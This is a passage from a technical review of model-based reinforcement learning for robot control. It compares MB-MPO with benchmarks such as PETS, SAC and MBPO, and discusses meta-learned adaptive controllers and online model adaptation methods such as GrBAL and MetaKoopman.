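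To support their approach to data collection, Clavera and colleagues cite *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, an algorithm that trains a learner to imitate an expert. After each round, DAgger adds the situations the learner reached to the training data, so the data gradually cover what the learner will meet when it acts alone. Ross and Bagnell (2012) extended the method to learned dynamics models in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and their analysis shows which problems repeated data collection can fix.

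Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the agent computes from its model, and $\pi'$ any other policy it might be compared with. For each policy, let c be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often they appear in the data. If $\hat\pi$ spends 10% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, for instance, then $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 100. When the agent fits a model once to a fixed dataset and plans perfectly with it, the extra cost of $\hat\pi$ compared with $\pi'$ is at most

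$$\tfrac12\,(c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'})\,H\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the model's average error on the data and H grows with the square of the effective horizon. The term $c_{\hat\pi}$ expresses the danger of model exploitation, because the agent can choose a policy that goes exactly where there are few data.

The iterative method collects half of each new batch with the current policy and half from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's flights with added noise. Its bound is $c_{\pi'}H\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more rounds, so it no longer contains the dangerous ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$. This holds even if no model in the class can match the real environment exactly. In Ross and Bagnell's summary, either the method finds good policies or no available model fits all the collected data well.

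They tested this with a simulated helicopter learning to hover. In one version, the controls took effect one step late, so the current state alone was not enough to predict the next one. No amount of data could therefore make a linear model of the state and controls correct. The iterative method still learned to hover well and eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller was derived from the true dynamics linearised around the hovering position. Its model had become more accurate in the states the helicopter visited, even though it could not be right everywhere. Similarly, the real data that MB-MPO collects may reduce the practical effect of an error shared by all the models in its ensemble without removing the cause.

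The remaining ratio, $c_{\pi'}$, shows what this process can miss. If all the models wrongly predict that a good movement will make the robot fall, training does not reward any policy for trying it, so the error can persist. Ross and Bagnell therefore require exploration data in every round. An earlier algorithm that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first but then plateaued, which they attribute to a lack of exploration.

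MB-MPO has a similar gap. It uses random actions only in its first round, so after ten rounds of equal size they make up 10% of the data. The adapted policies and the randomness in their actions add some variety, but all the policies start from the same one and are adapted to increase the reward their models predict.

More data also can't make up for information missing from the models' inputs, such as whether a foot is touching the ground. New policies may change how often each outcome occurs in the data, which would shift the average the models predict, but that average will still be wrong in both cases.

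## Comparisons with methods that do not train for adaptation

The main result of Clavera and colleagues' MB-MPO paper is that the method matched the final performance of model-free methods, which learn without a dynamics model, on six simulated tasks with 10 to 100 times less real experience. The three hardest robots (the ant, the hopper and the walker) needed about 100 times less, the equivalent of 90 minutes in the real world. MB-MPO also learned faster than ME-TRPO and ended up with better policies on the complex tasks. Each result is an average over at least three random seeds, with episodes of 200 steps.

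How impressive this is depends on the methods used for comparison, which were DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR. TRPO and PPO use each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discard it. Clavera and colleagues did not include soft actor-critic (SAC), which had appeared some months earlier and learns repeatedly from stored experience. SAC turned out to be a much stronger rival.

### A benchmark with longer episodes

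Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 model-based and 4 model-free methods in 18 simulated environments, with 200,000 real steps and four random seeds per method. Episodes on the simulated robots lasted 1,000 steps, five times as long as in the original MB-MPO experiments. Clavera and Abbeel co-wrote both the benchmark and the MB-MPO paper, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test of MB-MPO, but a careless setup is unlikely to explain the method's bad results. Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately. For MB-MPO they tried inner step sizes of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01, but not zero, which would have turned adaptation off, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

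PETS, the replanning method of Chua and colleagues, was one of the strongest competing methods. It has no policy network. Before every real step, PETS draws hundreds of candidate action sequences and predicts the return of each with an ensemble of probabilistic models. It then draws new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats this a few times. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the state that results. PETS doesn't train for adaptation, but it can correct for a wrong prediction one step later.

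| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-MPO | 3,639 ± 1,186 | 706 ± 147 | 333 ± 1,190 | −1,546 ± 217 |
| ME-TRPO | 2,284 ± 900 | 282 ± 18 | 1,273 ± 501 | −1,609 ± 658 |
| PETS | 2,795 ± 880 | 1,166 ± 227 | 1,125 ± 680 | 260 ± 537 |
| SAC | 4,001 ± 202 | 507 ± 165 | 726 ± 676 | −416 ± 588 |
| Random actions | −288 ± 66 | 474 ± 41 | −2,573 ± 631 | −2,457 ± 345 |

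The ± figures are standard deviations. If they reflect the spread between the four runs, MB-MPO's lead over ME-TRPO is 5.7 standard errors on the ant, 1.8 on the half-cheetah and 0.2 on the walker, while ME-TRPO leads by 1.5 on the hopper. Only the ant result is clear, and ME-TRPO did worse than random actions on that task.

Neither method learned to walk. The walker's reward is its forward speed, minus penalties for large forces and for deviating from a body height of 1.3, plus a bonus of 1 per step. A walker lying with its body at 0.3 loses 3 points and gains 1 at each step, for a total of −2,000 over an episode before counting any movement. A score of −1,546 therefore suggests that the robot spends much of its time on the ground.

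MB-MPO had the higher average in 12 of the 18 environments, and ME-TRPO in the other 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to MB-MPO would occur about one time in eight. Among ten model-based methods, MB-MPO's mean rank was 4.7 and ME-TRPO's was 5.7. PETS and SLBO tied for the best mean rank, 4.0. SLBO is a variant of ME-TRPO that trains its models on predictions several steps long and has no inner step. ME-TRPO can therefore be improved without adaptation, and in this benchmark SLBO improved on its mean rank by more than MB-MPO did.

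SAC scored higher than MB-MPO in 13 of the 18 environments. On the half-cheetah, TRPO and PPO had learned almost nothing after 200,000 steps, with scores of −12 and 17, while SAC had reached 4,001. MB-MPO thus needed much less data than methods that use data particularly inefficiently, but it had no general advantage over SAC.

Wang and colleagues also tested five versions of the robot tasks in which a fall ends the episode. Ending episodes early usually helps model-free methods, because they waste less time in hopeless states. MB-MPO scored worse than random actions in three of the five, and the researchers could not make early termination work well with any type of model-based method.

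### Noise

In another set of tests, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's observations or actions. With observation noise of standard deviation 0.1, MB-MPO's score on the half-cheetah fell by 35%, PETS's by 33% and ME-TRPO's by 82%. When the standard deviation was 0.01, MB-MPO's score did not fall, while ME-TRPO's fell by 39%. The benchmark paper describes MB-MPO as "very robust against noise".

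Measurement noise can also give the models a shared error. A network trained on noisy measurements tends to underestimate how strongly the next state depends on the current one, and all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same measurements. The half-cheetah result is therefore some evidence that MB-MPO works despite mild shared errors, as it did when Clavera and colleagues added offsets to its models.

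On the cart-pole, by contrast, adding observation noise of 0.1 lowered MB-MPO's average score from 199 to −65, while ME-TRPO's rose from 160 to 175. MB-MPO's standard deviation with noise was 543, about twice the drop in its average. Three runs scoring 199 and one scoring about −860 would produce similar figures, so a single very bad run may explain the drop, though even one such failure would matter on a physical robot.

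### More data did not close the gap

Clavera and colleagues expect MB-MPO to reach optimal policies once it has enough data to make its models accurate. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on the same four robots with a million steps instead of 200,000. MB-MPO's score rose from 3,639 to 4,513 on the half-cheetah and from 706 to 811 on the ant, but fell from 333 to −495 on the hopper and from −1,546 to −1,794 on the walker. SAC reached 6,096 on the half-cheetah, 2,990 on the ant, 3,020 on the hopper and 3,941 on the walker.

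Wang and colleagues call this levelling-off the *dynamics bottleneck*, and it affected the other model-based methods too. The learned models seem to be the main cause. When they gave PETS's planner the true dynamics of the ant, it scored 12,115, but with learned models it was still at 1,675 after a million steps. They suggest that errors build up over a rollout, and that the policy and the models can also keep each other from improving, because a mediocre policy collects data only about mediocre behaviour and training on models fitted to those data does not change the policy.

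Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Exploration*, ran a similar comparison with eight seeds on four tasks, but the task versions differ too much for scores to be compared between the two papers. After a million steps, MB-MPO scored higher than ME-TRPO on all four tasks, lower than SLBO on three and lower than SAC on all four. MB-MPO stopped improving after 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

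Their own method tests the idea of a trap. It uses a planner and ensemble like those of PETS, but adds a reward for reaching states where the predicted outcome is uncertain. This reward starts at zero and grows as the models improve, because early uncertainty estimates are unreliable. The method scored 3,441 on the ant, compared with 1,383 for PETS, and kept improving for 700,000 steps. A lack of exploration therefore seems to explain much of the bottleneck, and MB-MPO has no such reward.

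### Computing cost and asynchronous training

MB-MPO is also slow to train. It took 55.2 hours for 200,000 steps on the ant, compared with 3.5 for ME-TRPO, 6.5 for PETS and 3.2 for SAC. On the half-cheetah, the gap with ME-TRPO was smaller, at 17.4 hours against 5.2. MB-MPO's inner step adds computation, but the algorithm may not account for the whole sixteenfold difference from ME-TRPO on the ant, because MB-MPO ran on eight processors and ME-TRPO on four with a graphics card.

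Clavera and colleagues had given a more favourable figure for the half-cheetah, on which MB-MPO took 7 hours to reach maximum performance, only slightly longer than the 5.5 for TRPO. TRPO needed 70 times as much experience, however, and on a real robot collecting that experience would take far longer than the computing. The finished MB-MPO policy also takes little computation to run, and in the benchmark it could choose actions in real time, unlike PETS.

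Zhang and colleagues run data collection, model training and policy training in parallel so that none waits for the others. The total training time is then little more than the time the robot needs to move. They applied this scheme to MB-MPO, ME-TRPO and a version of ME-TRPO that uses PPO. On simulated robots, timed as if they were moving in the real world, all three methods learned much faster than they did without it.

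The two ME-TRPO variants generally converged faster than MB-MPO, both with and without the parallel scheme. MB-MPO's slow policy updates are a particular disadvantage in the parallel scheme, because the robot keeps collecting episodes while the policy has hardly changed. As a result, MB-MPO needed more real experience than it otherwise would have.

Zhang and colleagues showed that frequent model updates reduce overfitting in ME-TRPO, which does not train for adaptation, so the benefit does not depend on adaptation. On the physical PR2 arm, they used MB-MPO as the base algorithm and did not try one that needs less computation.

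### Short rollouts from real states

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), by Janner and colleagues, starts each imagined rollout from a real state drawn at random from the agent's stored experience, whereas MB-MPO and ME-TRPO start at the beginning of an episode. Each MBPO rollout runs for only k steps, and on the hopper k grew from 1 to 15 during training. The models form an ensemble of probabilistic networks, and a random member predicts each step. SAC then learns from many of these *branched rollouts*, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

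Starting from a real state leaves errors little time to build up. In the earlier example of the unstable pole, the prediction was off by 2.1 radians after 50 steps but only 0.22 after 15. This protection also works against errors the models share, because it doesn't rely on them disagreeing.

The drawback is that the starting states come from earlier policies, and the current policy may visit quite different ones. Janner and colleagues prove a bound that covers both problems. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error under the current policy, both measured as total variation distances. Once its first two terms are combined, the bound on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from branched rollouts is

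$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Longer rollouts shrink the first term, since the current policy has more time to move away from the old states, but they increase the second. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound exactly when

$$\varepsilon_m<\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi .$$

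This bound therefore justifies using the model only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. An earlier version of the bound makes a worst-case assumption about new states and replaces $\varepsilon_m$ with the error on the old data plus $2\varepsilon_\pi$. That sum is always larger than $\varepsilon_\pi$, so the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model. However, Janner and colleagues found that with more training data, the error grows more slowly as the policy changes, which can justify rollouts of a few steps.

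The bound is too loose to be a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_m=0.09$, the best k is 11, but this lowers the bound only from 2,000 at k = 0 to about 1,989, far above the maximum possible return of 100.

MBPO's experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. On the ant, with full episodes of 1,000 steps, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on the hopper and 40 minutes on the walker. SAC without a model could not match this even with as many updates per real step, so the imagined data helped. Single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

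### Do short rollouts prevent exploitation?

Janner and colleagues conclude that an ensemble with short rollouts is "sufficient to prevent model exploitation". They base this on a trained hopper policy whose returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment. On the other tasks, the models tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead them to overestimate it.

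But even a one-step rollout can mislead the policy, because SAC evaluates an action partly by the estimated value of the next state, which includes reward expected long after the rollout ends. If every model wrongly predicts that a hard shove leaves the pole upright, SAC's estimate for the shove includes all the future reward expected from an upright pole.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO's success depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With one-step rollouts, it learned faster than SAC on six robots from OpenAI Gym, the collection that most of the earlier studies used. They then tested the same settings on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine. On 6 of 15 difficult tasks, MBPO never became better than a random policy. SAC, which is MBPO without the imagined data, learned all six.

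In these failures, the models' prediction error stayed above 100% of the size of the quantity predicted on the DeepMind hopper tasks, and above 25% on the other tasks. On the Gym tasks, it settled well below 25%. Short rollouts therefore do not protect against model error when even the next-step prediction is badly wrong. Several modern remedies sometimes helped but did not fix the problem consistently. Aligned Latent Models, a second method that trains on imagined data, failed on the same tasks.

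Testing MBPO widely also used to take a lot of computing time. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that one of their comparisons, on six tasks, would have taken more than 100 days on a graphics card with the original code. Their faster version took about four days.

No published study seems to compare MBPO and MB-MPO directly. Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with PETS, SLBO and STEVE, another method that uses short rollouts. MBPO and MB-MPO can be compared indirectly through SLBO, which learned more slowly than MBPO but beat MB-MPO on three of the four tasks in *Planning with Exploration*. This suggests that MBPO would beat MB-MPO on many tasks, but such a result would not show that short rollouts are better than adaptation, because MBPO also uses SAC where MB-MPO uses TRPO. The benchmark shows that this difference alone can have a large effect.

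### Current practice

Two families of methods, Dreamer and TD-MPC, now dominate model-based learning for continuous control, according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026). Both predict a compact internal code for the state instead of the state itself. Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts, while TD-MPC plans before each action, much as PETS does. TD-MPC also uses a value network to estimate the return beyond the end of the plan, so it needs to predict only a few steps. *VIGOR* (2026) describes the same two families as the accepted state of the art for control from camera images.

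Neither family trains a policy to adapt to each member of an ensemble. Recent papers such as *Dream-MPC* and *DPMPC* (2026) compare their methods with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC2's successors, and MB-MPO is no longer among the usual baselines. Its absence is only weak evidence against adaptation, since the newer methods differ from MB-MPO in almost every other respect too. They are certainly more practical to train. In the *DPMPC* experiments, TD-MPC2 completed 2 million steps with a simulated running dog in 5.3 hours on one graphics card. MB-MPO took 55 hours to complete a tenth as many steps on the ant.

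Model-free methods have also improved. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) lists scores on a half-cheetah task of 917 for DreamerV3, 914 for TD-MPC2 and 863 for the model-free method BRO. On a hopping task, BRO scored 295, above DreamerV3's 116 but below TD-MPC2's 425.

Ensembles remain in use. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls the ensemble of probabilistic networks a particularly successful design and describes the usual practice of picking a random member for each step of a rollout. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) added an ensemble to the TD-MPC family of methods. Its planner predicts the result of each action sequence separately with every dynamics model and averages the estimated returns, so its objective resembles ME-TRPO's average return. With this and other changes, EfficientTDMPC matched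 the final performance of BMPC, a recent TD-MPC method, with 57% fewer real steps.

The reward and value networks are trained on the states that the models predict, which offers some protection against errors the models share. The reward network must output the reward the agent actually received, so if all the models overpredict a robot's speed by the same amount, it can learn to subtract the excess. This correction is reliable only for actions like those in the data, and a planner that searches for high returns may well propose others.

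Evers and colleagues therefore penalise disagreement between return estimates in one part of training, where the policy learns to imitate plans recomputed for old states. The robot never carries out these plans, so real experience can't expose their mistakes. The penalty steers the plans towards actions on which the estimates agree, but it can't detect an error that all the estimates share. It may also make the policy too cautious. Evers and colleagues cite findings that this kind of pessimism is critical on a set of humanoid tasks but can reduce performance on the DeepMind Control Suite.

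## Controllers and models that adapt while running

MB-MPO's inner step runs only on imagined rollouts, so it can't respond to anything that happens in the real environment. Other systems adapt while the robot is working, either by correcting the controller directly or by correcting the dynamics model and using a planner to choose new actions. Both approaches can detect an error that all the models share, because they compare predictions with what happened.

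### Training a controller on many winds

Suppose a drone has to follow a path in a wind of unknown speed. Engineers have studied such problems since at least the 1950s under the name *adaptive control*. An adaptive controller has adjustable parameters and a fixed formula, the *adaptation law*, that corrects them continuously during flight. Traditional designs require the engineer to know what form the unknown force takes, which is difficult for air resistance or contact with objects. Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, proposed learning the form from recorded flights, and credit Clavera and colleagues with the idea of training on an ensemble. Their method has five steps:

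1. Fly the drone along random 30-second paths with a simple controller, each time in a different constant wind, and record its motion and thrust 100 times a second.
2. Fit a small neural network to each flight, as a dynamics model of the drone in that wind.
3. Simulate the adaptive controller in these models on a set of five-second target paths, with the adaptation law running.
4. Adjust the controller's trainable parts by gradient descent to reduce the average tracking error, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 updates.
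5. Fly the drone with the trained controller. From now on, only the adaptation law changes anything.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the simulated flight along target path $x_i^*$ in model j, and $u_{ij}$ the thrust it uses. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac1T\int_0^T\Big(\|x_{ij}(t)-x_i^*(t)\|^2+\mu\,\|u_{ij}(t)\|^2\Big)\,dt .$$

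The first term penalises straying from the path, and the second, with μ = 0.001, penalises heavy thrust. Like MB-MPO's objective, this one measures performance with adaptation included. But here the controller is deterministic and the models are differentiable, so a program can calculate the gradient through the whole simulation. This avoids the noisy estimates that make MAML's outer gradient troublesome in reinforcement learning.

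### The adaptation law

The controller estimates the wind's force as a weighted sum of *features*, which are functions of position and velocity that a neural network computes. Training fixes the network, and in flight the adaptation law changes only the weights. An example in one dimension shows how this can be enough. If the wind speed W is greater than the drone's speed v in the same direction, the drag is proportional to

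$$(W-v)^2=W^2\cdot 1-2W\cdot v+1\cdot v^2 .$$

The features 1, v and v² are the same in every wind and only their weights change, so a controller that learned them in gentle winds could also represent the force of a gale.

For a drone of mass 1, write the unknown force as $A\cdot y$, where y lists the features and A the correct weights. Let $\hat A$ be the current estimate of A, and $\tilde q$ the drone's distance from its target position. The controller combines the errors in position and velocity into a single number, $\rho=\dot{\tilde q}+\lambda\tilde q$, where the dot means rate of change. It supplies the thrust that the path requires, subtracts the estimated force $\hat A\cdot y$, and pushes back against the error in proportion to ρ. The error and the weights then change as follows:

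$$\dot\rho=(A-\hat A)\cdot y-k\rho,\qquad \dot{\hat A}=\gamma\,\rho\,y .$$

The second equation is the adaptation law. The positive constants λ, k and γ are the gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts and are learned during training along with the features. If the drone drifts to the right of its path while a feature is positive, the law raises the estimate of the rightward force, and the controller pushes harder to the left.

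The stability argument uses a quantity that adds the tracking error to the error in the weights:

$$V=\tfrac12\rho^2+\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\|\hat A-A\|^2,\qquad \dot V=-k\rho^2 .$$

The terms that contain the unknown A cancel in V's derivative, so V can never increase, and the sum of $k\rho^2$ over the whole flight can't exceed V's starting value. Under mild smoothness conditions, the tracking error must go to zero. The published proof, which goes back to work by Slotine and Li in 1987, uses the same argument for robots with many joints.

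Once the drone is on its path, ρ is zero and learning stops, even if the weights would be wrong for another manoeuvre. Richards and colleagues describe this as learning on a "need-to-know" basis.

The guarantee assumes that the features can represent the force exactly, that the correct weights stay constant, that the engineer knows the rest of the physics, and that the motors can push directly against the force. These are strong assumptions, but general meta-reinforcement learning offers no comparable guarantee. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) attributes its stability guarantees to a similarly narrow scope, which is adapting to one hidden parameter within one physical task.

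### Different conditions or different guesses

MB-MPO's five models all approximate one environment, so with more data they should come to agree, leaving the policy little to adapt to. The drone models describe different winds, so a model for 2 metres per second should differ from a model for 5 however much data there is. For the drone models, much of the individual part $d_k$ is therefore a real difference between conditions instead of an error. Adapting to it in training prepares the policy to adapt to changing conditions in flight, as it will have to.

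The models can also be fairly crude. They only need to capture roughly how the dynamics vary with the wind, because the adaptation law will correct the controller in flight. However, someone has to record the robot in varied conditions, and each condition has to hold steady long enough to fit a model. Models fitted only to recordings made in still air would give different estimates of the dynamics there, but wouldn't capture how wind changes them. The models can also share errors, since the same sensors and simple controller produce all the data.

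### Tracking results

Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Control-oriented meta-learning* on two simulated drones that move in a vertical plane. Wind speeds went up to 6 metres per second in training and up to 9 in testing. The drag on a stationary drone is 2.25 times as large at 9 metres per second as at 6. They tested each controller on 200 paths and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

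The first drone can push in any direction. One baseline was a PID controller, a standard industrial design that adds up past errors to counter a steady push. With matching gains, PID is equivalent to the adaptive controller with a single constant feature, so this comparison shows how much the learned features help. PID usually had the largest tracking error. Another baseline used the same adaptation law with features trained to predict the recorded motion. The features trained for tracking gave smaller errors with every set of gains tested, except that the prediction-trained features matched them with many flights and certain gains. The error of the tracking-trained features hardly changed as the number of recorded flights rose from 2 to 50. The better tracking sometimes took slightly more thrust.

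The second drone has to tilt before it can move sideways, and its motors can't directly oppose all of the drag, so the stability guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The new controller still had the smallest error. It also recovered from a changing wind that peaked at 8 metres per second, while the others strayed badly. The trained gains also improved a controller without an adaptation law, so part of the benefit came from better gains. But those gains came from training with adaptation switched on. The experiments did not include gains trained on the same models without the law, which would be a closer counterpart to running MB-MPO with α = 0.

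Later controllers use similar designs. *Human-Robot Interaction via Meta-Learning Based Mode Recognition and Adaptive Control* (2026) combines a known physical model of a robot arm with meta-learned features, adaptive weights and strong feedback. *MetaTune* (2026) instead adjusts a quadrotor's gains during flight. In a detailed simulator, a controller with fixed gains did about as well as MetaTune at 2 metres per second, and slightly better in some cases with weak disturbances. Under strong, persistent disturbances, the fixed-gain controller lost accuracy much faster than MetaTune.

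### Adapting the dynamics model and replanning

The alternative is to keep correcting the dynamics model and plan again after every step. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used MAML for this in a method called GrBAL. Let φ be the weights of the dynamics model and L its prediction error. Training minimises

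$$L_{\text{next }K}(\phi'),\qquad \phi'=\phi-\alpha\nabla_\phi L_{\text{last }M}(\phi),$$

averaged over many short stretches of recorded movement. The model takes a gradient step on the last M time steps, and training scores it on the next K. This is ordinary supervised learning on stored data, so the outer gradient has none of the sampling problems of a policy gradient.

At every time step during testing, GrBAL adapts the model to the last M steps, plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first one and resets the weights to φ. The method assumes only that conditions stay constant over intervals shorter than a second, and it needs no signal when they change. A second version, ReBAL, uses a recurrent network that learns its own update rule and stores information from past observations in its internal state.

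The researchers trained both versions on simulated robots in varied conditions, with the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience. They then disabled a joint of the half-cheetah or a leg of the ant, sometimes in the middle of a run, or made the half-cheetah cross steep hills and floating blocks. GrBAL generally did better than ReBAL. On the blocks, and on the ant that lost a leg during a run, it even beat a model without adaptation that had unlimited data from the test environment. A fixed model can't be right both before and after a leg fails if its input doesn't show the failure. Model-free MAML reached a higher return on the ant with a disabled leg, but needed far more data. (The paper gives the difference as a factor of 1,000, but also puts the model-free training at about two days, which is only 16 to 32 times as long.)

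One comparison separates the effect of training a model to adapt from the effect of adaptation itself. The researchers took an ordinary dynamics model and gave it the same kind of gradient step at test time. With the step, the model coped better with unfamiliar conditions but did worse where conditions changed quickly, which the researchers attribute to slow adaptation. GrBAL beat the ordinary model both with and without the step, so the meta-learned starting weights mattered. The MB-MPO experiments lack a similar test for a policy.

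GrBAL also controlled a small six-legged robot, choosing leg speeds ten times a second. It trained on about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces, carpet, styrofoam and turf. Adaptation made no clear difference on these familiar surfaces. In 12 path-following tests, GrBAL did better in five, an ordinary model did better in six, and they tied in one. GrBAL was much better when the robot lost a leg, walked across a slope, pulled a load or received wrong estimates of its own orientation, none of which had occurred in training.

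### Faster updates and longer histories

*MetaKoopman* (Selim, Bhat and Johansson, 2026) replaces the gradient step with an exact formula. A neural network converts the robot's recent movements into a longer list of numbers, chosen so that each list is nearly a linear function of the one before. After training, the network stays fixed, and the formula updates only the matrix of this linear function, using the last 16 steps.

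For a single coefficient, the update is

$$\hat m=\frac{v\,m_0+\sum_t z_t\,x_{t+1}}{v+\sum_t z_t^2},$$

where $m_0$ is the value from training, v is the weight given to it, $z_t$ is an input and $x_{t+1}$ the outcome. Suppose training has taught the model that one unit of braking slows a truck by one unit, with v = 4. On ice, 16 steps of unit braking each slow it by only 0.5. The new coefficient is (4 + 8)/(4 + 16) = 0.6, so one update covers 80% of the distance to the right answer.

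On data from a 37.5-ton truck, MetaKoopman's squared prediction error was 0.060, against 0.092 for GrBAL. Its error was also lower on a half-cheetah whose conditions never changed, 0.62 against 0.74, so better adaptation can't explain the whole advantage. With one past step instead of 16, MetaKoopman's error on the truck rose to 0.089, nearly the same as GrBAL's, so the history seems to account for most of the advantage there. On a hopper with altered gravity, the same change raised its error only from 0.037 to 0.048, while GrBAL's was 0.093, which suggests that most of that advantage comes from the form of the model. Adaptation didn't always improve prediction. On the ant with disabled joints, an ensemble that doesn't adapt had an error of 0.26, against 0.29 for GrBAL.

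Selim and colleagues also tested the truck on a closed winter track with a safety driver. With MetaKoopman, the truck stopped accurately after crossing from snow to polished ice, whereas with models that did not adapt, it overshot the stopping point. When a virtual obstacle appeared on a snowy road, the adapted model predicted that the truck couldn't brake in time, so the planner changed lanes.

A sequence model can adapt without changing its weights by taking recent movements as part of its input. Moroncelli, Rufolo and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Sequence Models for Generative In-Context Meta-Learning of Robot Dynamics*, trained such models on 3.5 million simulated trajectories of robot arms with randomised physical properties. Each model receives 320 time steps of torques and joint movements and predicts the next 80 from the planned torques. A Transformer that gives a single prediction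 did well on familiar torque patterns but poorly at frequencies outside its training range. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a prediction, lost much less accuracy. The tests mainly used unfamiliar torque signals, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics. Training on a wider range of data also improved the Transformer considerably.

Diffusion takes roughly a hundred times as long as the Transformer. If refinement starts from the previous prediction, 5 steps can replace the usual 100, which cuts the time to about 40 milliseconds. This shortcut made some of the diffusion models much less accurate but hardly affected one built on a Transformer. The researchers have not yet used these models to control a robot. By comparison, MetaKoopman took 0.087 milliseconds per step on the truck data, and GrBAL took 0.37.

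Other current work adapts a model on the robot itself. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (Altawaitan and Atanasov, 2026) updates a neural dynamics model on board a real quadrotor, restricting each update to a few directions to make it fast enough. *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025) keeps a physical model and adapts only a learned correction to it, using prediction errors from the last second. *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026) uses MAML to tune a planner while also updating its model. On a real device that balances a ball on a plate, combining MAML tuning with model updates improved performance and sped up tuning.

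### Prediction error against reward

A prediction error is available after every time step, and it has a direction as well as a size. If the model expected the robot to move at 2.5 metres per second and the robot moves at 2.0, the model should predict 0.5 less. A reward doesn't identify the better action, so the learner has to try different actions and compare their results. In a long episode, it also has to work out which action led to the reward.

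Wind might accelerate a hovering drone by 1 unit while the controller supplies no thrust against it. If the acceleration sensor has noise of standard deviation 0.1, a single reading typically gives the missing force to within 10%. A policy-gradient learner might instead try thrusts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, with a reward of minus the squared acceleration. The true gradient has size 2. With an average-reward baseline, the estimate from one trial has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about 260 trials. This is an easy case because each trial has only one action.

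Running 260 trials on a real robot would take time and perhaps cause a few crashes. Richards and colleagues similarly argue that adapting with policy gradients, as MAML and MB-MPO do, slows control loops because each update needs samples and gradients.

Reward measures what the robot is meant to achieve, whereas a model update may only improve the prediction of an irrelevant detail. A model also needs a planner to turn good predictions into good actions. The adaptive controller's tracking error arrives continuously, like prediction error, and measures the task itself, like reward, but it is available only when the task is to follow a known path.

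### Errors that remain

Fast correction works only within the form that training has fixed. Suppose the wind's force includes a part δ that no weighting of the features can represent. The stability calculation then gives

$$\dot V=-k\rho^2+\rho\,\delta .$$

V can now increase, and the tracking error may not shrink to zero. If δ never exceeds $\delta_{\max}$ in size, the root-mean-square value of ρ over a long flight is at most about $\delta_{\max}/k$. With k = 10 and features that miss a force of up to 0.5, this limit is 0.05. A larger k would lower the limit but make the controller react more strongly to sensor noise. So the drone may still fly acceptably with imperfect features, but it then relies partly on strong feedback, and the weights may drift.

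MetaKoopman has a similar limitation, because its encoder stays fixed. If the encoder didn't learn to distinguish two situations during training, changing the matrix can't separate them. GrBAL can change every weight in its network, but a single small step may not correct much of an error if meta-training didn't include that kind of error.

Recent data can make up for a missing state variable that changes slowly, such as the weight of a load or the grip of a road. Foot contact, which Kurutach and colleagues left out of some models, can change several times within the data used for one update, so an update that averages over those steps may fit neither the steps with contact nor those without it. A model also can't adapt to a new surface, such as ice, until the robot or vehicle has touched it.

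Replanning limits how far errors build up, but *SkyJEPA* (2026) points out that online updates alone don't stop errors from compounding in long predictions. Updates also take computing power, and the system needs safeguards in case a half-adapted model makes the controller unstable.

When quick corrections aren't enough, a slower option is to collect new data and retrain, as in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. For each new condition, the researchers recorded about 30 minutes of a legged robot's movements, using 20 different policies. The original policy had failed all five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oiled ground. The retrained policies succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground.

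## Policies that adapt from the history of an episode

GrBAL and the adaptive controller change a model or a set of weights while the robot is moving. A policy can also adapt with its weights frozen if its actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current state. Such a policy can change its behaviour after a single unexpected movement. MB-MPO's policy is Markov, so it responds to a given state in the same way whatever happened earlier in the episode, and only a gradient step can change that response.

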